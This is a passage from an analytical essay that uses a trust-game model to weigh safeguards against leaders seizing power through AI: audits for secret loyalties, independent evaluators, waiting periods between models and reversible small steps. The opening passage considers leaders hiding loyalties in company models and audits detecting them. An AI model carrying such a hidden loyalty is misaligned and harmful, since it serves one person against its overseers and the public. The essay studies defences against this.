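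An audit for secret loyalties would examine a model, its training data and the code that trained it, so it would reveal more about the model than about the leader. Suppose p, the chance that a leader is principled, is 5 per cent, half of all opportunists have already hidden a loyalty in their company's model, and an audit would detect it 80 per cent of the time with no false alarms. A clean result lowers the chance of a hidden loyalty from 47.5 to about 15 per cent, but raises p only to about 8 per cent, because most opportunists who pass have not yet hidden a loyalty (an original calculation with invented inputs). Auditors would have to repeat the audit for each new model, using AI tools that did not come from the company.

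Dilmé and Kolb showed for the chain store that a player has less incentive to build a reputation when news will soon expose them anyway. Better information from evaluators might therefore make opportunists behave worse until they are exposed.

The worry is smaller than it looks when the final prize is very large. In Case B with two rounds left, suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that news will expose an opportunist in time for people to remove them before the last round. Betraying now brings 2, while waiting brings 1 plus a 10 per cent chance of 1,000, an expected 101, so the opportunist still behaves well. The chance of betrayal in the last round falls from 95 to 9.5 per cent. The opportunist would give up on the prize and betray early only if exposure were more than 99.9 per cent certain, and the truster would then lose 1 instead of 99 (an original calculation). People who get information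 in time to refuse have less need to rely on reputation.

This information helps only if it arrives before the decisive moment and someone has the power to act on it. If refusal always failed, even perfect knowledge of the leader's type would change nothing. So it also matters who can end an evaluator's access. In their letter, the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed urged it to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

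### Smaller steps

A wait between models is meant to prevent a sudden leap, but Anthropic's 14-day wait would not delay one for long. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of self-improving models would bring AI to a critical level. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540 (an original calculation). Häggström thinks only stopping would avert the danger. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and "a first small step".

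In the trust game, the length of a wait matters less than what people can do during it. If nobody can refuse the next step, the wait only postpones the last round. But a wait turns one decisive step into two rounds if evaluators use it to examine the new model and a government can then block further training.

Dividing a step into smaller parts helps only modestly by itself, though. Suppose people divide the last step of Case A into ten equal parts and can refuse before each. Each part carries a tenth of the possible gain and a tenth of the possible loss, so L is still 99. Trust in the first part then requires a reputation of 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent, instead of 99 per cent. If smaller steps also let people repair most of the harm from a betrayal, bringing L down to 4 in each part, trust could begin at a reputation of 5 per cent, provided there were at least 14 parts (original calculations).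 Small steps are therefore most useful when people can reverse them, for example by shutting down a new model before armies and ministries depend on it.

Even then, the final part remains a last round unless people can still refuse after it. Waiting periods also have to keep up with the technology. If each generation of AI brings a bigger improvement than the one before, the steps between fixed waiting periods will keep getting larger.

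### Safeguards that a leader could remove

Anyone who means to take power will try to weaken these safeguards first. Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of them, but thinks some would survive, such as government oversight and technically enforced terms of service. Others become harder to remove once people have seen them work with few drawbacks. A company's own policy is much easier to change. Anthropic revised its new policy four times between February and July 2026, according to the version list in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), though a company can have good reasons to update a policy in a fast-moving field.

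Even opportunists may support strong checks on power while none of them knows who will win. An opportunist who would lose as much from a rival's seizure of power as they would gain from their own should want checks that stop everyone, as long as they think a rival is more likely to succeed. Support for such checks is therefore better evidence of a leader's principles when that leader expects to win, especially if they could not later undo the checks.
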